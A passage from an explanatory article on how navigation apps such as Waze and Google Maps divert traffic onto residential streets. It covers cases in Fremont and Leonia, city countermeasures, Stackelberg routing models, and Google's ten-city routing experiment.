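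Noe Veloso, the city's principal transportation engineer, looked up common commutes in the apps to see where they were sending people, and used the results to plan turn restrictions. When ABC7 News covered his work in *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*, Waze was directing drivers past Mission San Jose High School at about three o'clock, just as students were leaving. In another test, Google Maps offered a route through Fremont that took 28 minutes instead of 32. Veloso objected that saving four minutes was affecting a large part of the community.

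Cabannes found a larger saving for some trips, for which side roads could be 10 minutes faster than the freeway at peak times. So traffic in Fremont was not fully at equilibrium, and more drivers still had a reason to divert.

Cabannes blames both the apps and the growth in commuting for the traffic, but he can't tell from his data how much each contributed. Silicon Valley gained 152,000 jobs but only 28,000 homes between 2014 and 2018, and 86,000 of the new workers lived north or east of Fremont. Many of them would have had to drive past or through the city even without an app. The apps' effect is easiest to see in the choice of streets, because Veloso could watch them recommend specific turns. It is much harder to tell how much shorter Itua's wait would have been without the apps.

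### Harms in the news

Complaints like those in Fremont are common. In June 2016, the month of Bayen's slides, New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Road Less Traveled?* carried an NPR story from Sherman Oaks, a hillside neighbourhood between the San Fernando Valley and West Los Angeles. Bliss, who grew up there, writes that the city's studies found traffic had measurably worsened, partly because of the apps. She also remembers her father using back roads through Bel Air for decades. He had learned them from a street atlas, and the apps gave everyone the same kind of knowledge.

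In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic survey of such reports. They screened 3,052 news articles and kept 90, published between 2010 and 2023, each about a separate case of navigation technology causing trouble. Fifty were from the United Kingdom and 29 from the United States. Many articles reported more than one kind of harm.

| Harm reported | Articles out of 90 |
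|---|---|
| Congestion | 34 |
| Heavy goods vehicles on unsuitable roads | 21 |
| Drivers breaking traffic laws | 16 |
| Worries about safety | 14 |
| Daily inconvenience, such as blocked driveways | 13 |
| Damage to roads, vehicles or property | 11 |
| Accidents | 9 |
| Noise and air pollution | 8 |

Not all of these articles support Bayen's argument. In one case, a lorry got stuck on railway tracks in the English village of East Farleigh after its driver followed a navigation system down roads too small for it. A single driver with a bad map can cause that, whereas Bayen is concerned about too many people following good directions. The articles on congestion are much closer to his concern. Of the 90 articles, 59 mention traffic that navigation systems had redirected onto residential routes or shortcuts.

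The counts also don't measure how often apps are to blame. Schade and colleagues left out articles about cut-through traffic that didn't mention navigation technology, so their collection contains only cases in which it was blamed. They also note that the press repeatedly covered Leonia, a small town in New Jersey near the George Washington Bridge. In their discussion, they cite Thai and colleagues for the claim that more app routing increases the average travel time for all, although travel times fell in that paper's model.

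In his own review of 69 articles, Cabannes found that safety was the most common subject, appearing in 39, compared with 23 for congestion and 16 for noise and quality of life. One of his examples is Baxter Street in Los Angeles, which has a 32% gradient. In 2018 residents reported that apps were sending commuters over it to avoid a bottleneck on Glendale Boulevard. Drivers could not see oncoming cars over the top, and some spun out into gardens. The route was presumably faster, but travel time alone doesn't reflect whether drivers who don't know the hill can drive it safely.

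His figures for Leonia come from its mayor, who said that traffic on Fort Lee Road rose from 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 to 14,000 in 2017. Engineers design roads of that type for fewer than 6,300. Cabannes also mentions a pedestrian killed by a bus there in 2014, but traffic was still at the mayor's lower figure that year, so the death is poor evidence that the later traffic was dangerous.

### Google's Salt Lake City simulation

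The strongest reply from the companies' side is a simulation by Google researchers, including Cabannes, who was then on leave from Berkeley. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, by Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, modelled traffic in Salt Lake City from 7 am to 7 pm on a day in December 2020. In the first run, cars took routes derived from the location histories of Google users. In the second, the researchers randomly selected as many cars as had requested directions from Google Maps at that time of day and gave each the fastest route at departure. All other cars kept their old routes.

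The rerouted cars saved an average of 6.5% of travel time and 1.7% of carbon dioxide emissions. Among those whose route changed, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%. The true benefit may be larger, since some cars in the first run were probably already following an app.

But these averages cover only the rerouted cars. Arora and colleagues don't report whether trips became shorter or longer for the drivers who shared the roads with them. On Pigou's roads, suppose 50 drivers take the freeway, at 60 minutes each, and 50 take the side road, at 30. An app then moves 20 drivers from the freeway to the side road, where the trip now takes 42 minutes. Those 20 save 18 minutes each, or 360 in total, but the 50 already on the side road lose 12 minutes each, or 600 in total. Measuring only the rerouted drivers would show a saving of 30%, even though total travel time had increased.

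Salt Lake City may well have gained overall, because traffic was light during the pandemic and a rerouted car delays others very little on uncrowded roads. Arora and colleagues expect bigger savings once congestion returns. That is plausible for the drivers who follow the directions, but each of them would also delay other drivers more in heavier traffic. Cornacchia and colleagues cite the 6.5% as a benefit of Google's routing without mentioning that it is an average for routed vehicles only.

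## The remedies Bayen proposed and the test in ten cities

Bayen's main remedy is to change the advice that apps give. In 2018, according to Sanders, he was working on apps that would communicate with one another and send people along different routes. Bayen gives the example of a trip with three possible routes, which take 55, 56 and 58 minutes. An ordinary app recommends the first to everyone. Cooperating apps would send some drivers along the second or third before the first filled up, adding one or three minutes to their trips. Sanders adds that the routes should suit the road network as well as being equally good for the driver, which presumably rules out residential streets.

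The companies could agree to do this without a new law, but each has a reason to refuse. An app that sends some of its users the slower way speeds up the fast route for everyone else, including its rivals' customers. Users who notice can switch apps. In the article that Route Fifty reprinted, Madrigal calls such collaboration "a tough sell" for companies in fierce competition. A company with most of the market would keep more of the benefit, and Google owns both Google Maps and Waze. But when Fremont's engineer Noe Veloso dealt with the two apps in 2017, he learned that their operations were entirely separate.

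Bayen made several other suggestions in his 2017 interview with Wirtschafter, who added the idea of automated cars without attributing it to him.

| Proposal | Intended effect | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Apps and cities exchange data | Apps learn of closures and turn bans, and cities see where traffic goes | Agreement |
| State, regions, cities and companies work together | Apps and road planners stop working against each other | Agreement, with law for any binding rule |
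| A fee for every mile driven | People drive less | Law |
| A bonus for driving off-peak | Some trips move out of rush hour | Money, and law if the state pays through taxes or tolls |
| Automated cars that take the best route for society | Cars stop routing selfishly | The owners' consent, or law to compel them |

More than a hundred public agencies had already joined a Waze programme in which they report closures and new signs and receive anonymous traffic data in return. Bayen called such programmes "a win-win" and a step towards understanding the problem. In Fremont, Wirtschafter watched a driver ignore a new no-right-turn sign on a route that Google Maps was still recommending. Waze dropped the route soon after the city reported the sign, but Google Maps took more than three months, despite repeated messages from city staff. Reporting signs can stop apps from recommending illegal turns,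 but it doesn't stop them from sending through traffic down unsuitable streets where the route is legal and fast.

The per-mile fee could encourage drivers to use side streets if the rate were the same everywhere. In the group's Los Angeles model, total mileage fell as more people used apps, so the routes through side streets were shorter on average. A flat fee would make those routes cheaper as well as faster. A fee that varied by road would avoid this, and in 2016 Thai and colleagues listed GPS-based tolls built into the apps as an open question, along with more freeway capacity and better public transport. By 2018 Bayen was sceptical about new roads, telling Sanders that "we can't build our way out of congestion".

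The 2016 slides list automated driving among the trends that make the problem worse, because automated cars rely on the same navigation software. The cars would help only if they were programmed to take the best route for society. Such a car would sometimes take longer to get its owner to work, and Wirtschafter doubts that Americans would readily give up the choice of route.

### Steering only some of the drivers

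Stackelberg routing, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, does not require every driver to cooperate. A leader chooses routes for some drivers, taking into account how the others, acting selfishly, will respond. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) explains that a leader is needed because drivers cannot identify the socially better routes by themselves.

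Pigou's two roads give a simple illustration, which is not a model of Google's later experiment. At the user equilibrium everyone is on the side road and needs 60 minutes. If a leader controls a fraction $\beta$ of drivers, up to one half, and sends them all back to the freeway, the average trip takes

$$60\beta+60(1-\beta)^2\ \text{minutes}.$$

With 2% of drivers diverted, the average trip falls to 58.8 minutes. The diverted drivers still take 60 minutes, but each saves the other drivers a combined 59 minutes. With 10% diverted the average is 54.6 minutes, and with half diverted it is 45 minutes, which is the system optimum.

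This works so well because no selfish driver is left on the freeway to take the freed space. If traffic on the two roads doubles, drivers split evenly between them at equilibrium, and every trip takes 60 minutes. If a leader then moves 2% of drivers from the side road to the freeway, selfish freeway drivers switch to the side road until it takes 60 minutes again. Nobody saves time until the leader controls more than half of all drivers. So an app that controls a small share of drivers may save a lot of time on one network and none on another.

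Bayen was working on this problem before he began warning about apps. In *On Stackelberg routing on parallel networks with horizontal queues* (2012), Krichene, Reilly, Bayen and colleagues looked for the leader's best strategy on parallel roads where queues take up space. Such queues break the usual rule that travel time never falls as flow grows, because a jammed road carries few cars, and slowly. The same team reported in *Stackelberg Routing on Parallel Networks With Horizontal Queues* (2014) that the same demand can therefore lead to more than one equilibrium. A leader might then also help by moving traffic from a bad equilibrium to a better one.

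Others have studied larger networks. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González simulated central routing with different degrees of concern for the social good and found that a moderate degree was enough to save significant time. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) assumes that the leader controls the automated cars. It proves that, on networks of any shape with linear travel times, its strategy lowers the price of anarchy, defined as total travel time after the leader has acted divided by the lowest possible total. When automated cars are a negligible share of traffic, the guarantee is no better than the one for human drivers alone.

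### What cities did without the apps

Cities acted without waiting for the companies to cooperate. Fremont had put in three turn restrictions by early 2017. According to Cabannes, it also added stop signs and speed bumps, retimed its traffic signals and used electronic signs to discourage drivers from cutting through. Los Angeles made two blocks of the steep Baxter Street one-way in May 2018, so that through traffic could no longer drive up the hill.

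Pleasanton has the clearest result. Its first measures on Laurel Creek Drive reduced cut-through traffic there by 60%. The city later banned turns into the southbound street from Dublin Canyon. Cabannes doesn't report where the displaced cars went, so traffic fell on one street but not necessarily across the city.

Leonia, near the George Washington Bridge, went much further. In January 2018 it closed dozens of streets to outsiders (60 by Cabannes's count, more than 70 according to Courthouse News). The ban applied from 6 to 10 am and from 4 to 9 pm, seven days a week, and the fine was $200. People who lived or worked in the town could get a yellow tag for their cars. Local businesses suffered because customers found the town harder to reach.

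A resident of a nearby town sued within days. In August a judge struck down the ban because Leonia had not gotten permission from the state transportation department, as Fox 5 NY's *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers* reported. The town passed new ordinances, but the state's transportation commissioner rejected them in October 2020. In *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court upheld the rejection.

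The commissioner's reasons weaken Leonia as an example of what navigation apps do. Her department's traffic counts did not show that the town's rush-hour traffic came from drivers leaving the highways and cutting through to the bridge. Leonia relied heavily on a report from 1998, long before navigation apps. The court deferred to the commissioner's expertise, as courts usually do with agencies, so its ruling adds no independent evidence about the traffic. But the mayor's claim that traffic on Fort Lee Road more than tripled is weaker evidence of cut-through traffic than it first appears.

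San Francisco tried to charge drivers for using the "crooked" block of Lombard Street. Drivers would have needed a reservation and paid $5 on weekdays and $10 on weekends and holidays, according to KQED's *SF 'Running Out of Options'*. California cities need a state law before they can charge for driving on their own roads, as Dawid (2019) explains in *Social Equity Cited in Veto of California Road Pricing Bill*. The legislature passed one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2019 because he thought the charge was unfair to people who could not afford it. Per-mile fees could meet the same objection. In other respects, Lombard Street is a poor comparison, since most of its visitors are tourists who come to see the street rather than commuters sent there by an app.

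Cabannes writes that France's parliament passed rules for navigation apps in 2021 because reserving individual roads for residents takes a lot of paperwork and is possible only on some roads.

### The Fremont game

Speed bumps and stop signs reduce traffic from app users because apps recommend slower streets less often. These measures also slow down the people who live there. Cabannes built a small game to show this drawback.

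Twenty units of commuter traffic can take the freeway or cut through on Mission Boulevard. One unit of resident traffic always uses the first part of Mission Boulevard. If $h$ units of commuters cut through and the city adds a delay of $\pi$ to that first part, the travel times are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{freeway:}\quad & 8+(20-h)\\
\text{cut-through route:}\quad & \bigl(2+\pi+2(h+1)\bigr)+(4+2h)=8+\pi+4h\\
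\text{residents:}\quad & 2+\pi+2(h+1)=4+\pi+2h.
\end{aligned}$$

At the user equilibrium, the two commuter routes take equally long, which gives $h=4-\pi/5$. The city wants little cut-through traffic and short trips for residents, so it minimises $h^2$ plus twice the residents' travel time. The minimum is at $\pi=5$.

| | Commuters cutting through | Commuters' time | Residents' time | Total travel time |
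|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 4 | 24 | 12 | 492 |
| The city's best delay | 3 | 25 | 15 | 515 |
| No cut-through traffic and no delay | 0 | 28 | 4 | 564 |

The delay removes a quarter of the cut-through traffic but makes everyone's trip longer, including the residents'. The city's measure improves only slightly, from 40 to 39.

Cabannes treats the last row as the best possible regulation, because the city would slow down only the commuters who cut through. The 9 he gives for that case is the travel time on the cut-through route, which is now empty (his own formulas give 8). The commuters' own travel time is 28, on the freeway. To keep them there, a toll on the shortcut would have to be worth at least 20 units of time to them.

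That outcome is also not the system optimum. Total travel time is lowest, at 491.8, when 3.8 units of commuters cut through, so unregulated selfish routing is close to optimal. Banning the shortcut raises the total by about 15%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that two complaints Bayen often made together are separate. In this game, apps waste almost no time overall, yet residents' trips take three times as long as they would without the commuters.

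### The Google Maps experiment

Google tested spreading drivers over several routes in ten large American cities. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), both software engineers at Google Research, describe the experiment in *The power of collaboration* and name Bayen and Cabannes among their collaborators. The journal *Nature Cities* published the experiment as "Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions". Bayen has also consulted for Google and Waze, according to *Alexandre Bayen*, a profile on the company-staff site The Org, so he was not an independent judge of this test of his own idea.

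In each city the researchers chose about 100 regularly congested road segments. They then had Google Maps add a penalty to those segments when it compared routes. If another route took a similar time on similar types of road, the app now ranked it higher. The penalty can be seen as a rough stand-in for the delay that each car causes others on those segments.

For six months the app alternated by day between the modified routing and the normal one, applying each to the whole city. If the test had changed only randomly chosen trips, drivers who kept their old routes would also have benefited from the faster roads, and the comparison would have left out their gain. The citywide design also avoids the main weakness of Google's earlier Salt Lake City simulation, which reported savings only for the cars it rerouted.

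Fewer than 2% of observed trips got different directions. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2% (the median result, averaged across cities), and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1%. On all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks.

These gains are small for an individual driver. A driver would save about 12 seconds per ten minutes on targeted segments, and about six seconds on a 30-minute trip entirely on affected roads, or nine at peak times. But the app achieved these gains by changing very few trips, and drivers who didn't use it benefited too. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that greenhouse gas emissions could fall by thousands of tons per city per year.

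A diverted driver may travel faster but over a longer distance, so higher speeds don't always mean shorter trips. Arora and Kreidieh write that travel times also improved, but they give percentages only for speed and fuel. They don't state how much time the diverted drivers lost or gained, which a company would need to know before using such routing permanently.

Rival apps did not take part, so the experiment resembles Stackelberg routing with a single leader more than the cooperation Bayen had called for. Users of other apps were free to move onto the segments where traffic had eased, but they did not cancel out the gain. At least at this small scale, one large company can improve traffic without an agreement with its competitors.

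The test compared two versions of Google's routing, so it cannot show whether traffic would be better or worse without apps. Arora and Kreidieh also did not report any effects on residents, such as noise or safety. In Atlanta, the modified routing moved cars from the central highway to more roads, mostly on the outskirts. The preference for similar types of road should have kept many of those cars off residential streets, but people living along the busier routes might still have noticed the extra traffic.

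Arora and Kreidieh don't say whether Google told drivers or city governments about the test. A commenter on Hacker News, who listed the cities as Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, Philadelphia, Salt Lake City, San Francisco and Seattle, asked whether city planners had been involved and whether anyone had reviewed the experiment beforehand. Planners' involvement matters because a city that retimes signals or closes a turn, as Fremont did, needs to know why its traffic has changed.

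Comparing alternating days also cannot reveal induced demand. People decide where to live and whether to take the train over months or years, and they did not know which routing was in use on a given day. Any extra trips would therefore appear on both kinds of day and cancel out in the comparison. The effect of a 0.35% gain would probably be too small to notice anyway, but a permanent and more ambitious scheme could attract enough new traffic to offset part of its savings in time and fuel. Of Bayen's proposals, only the per-mile fee would directly discourage those extra trips.
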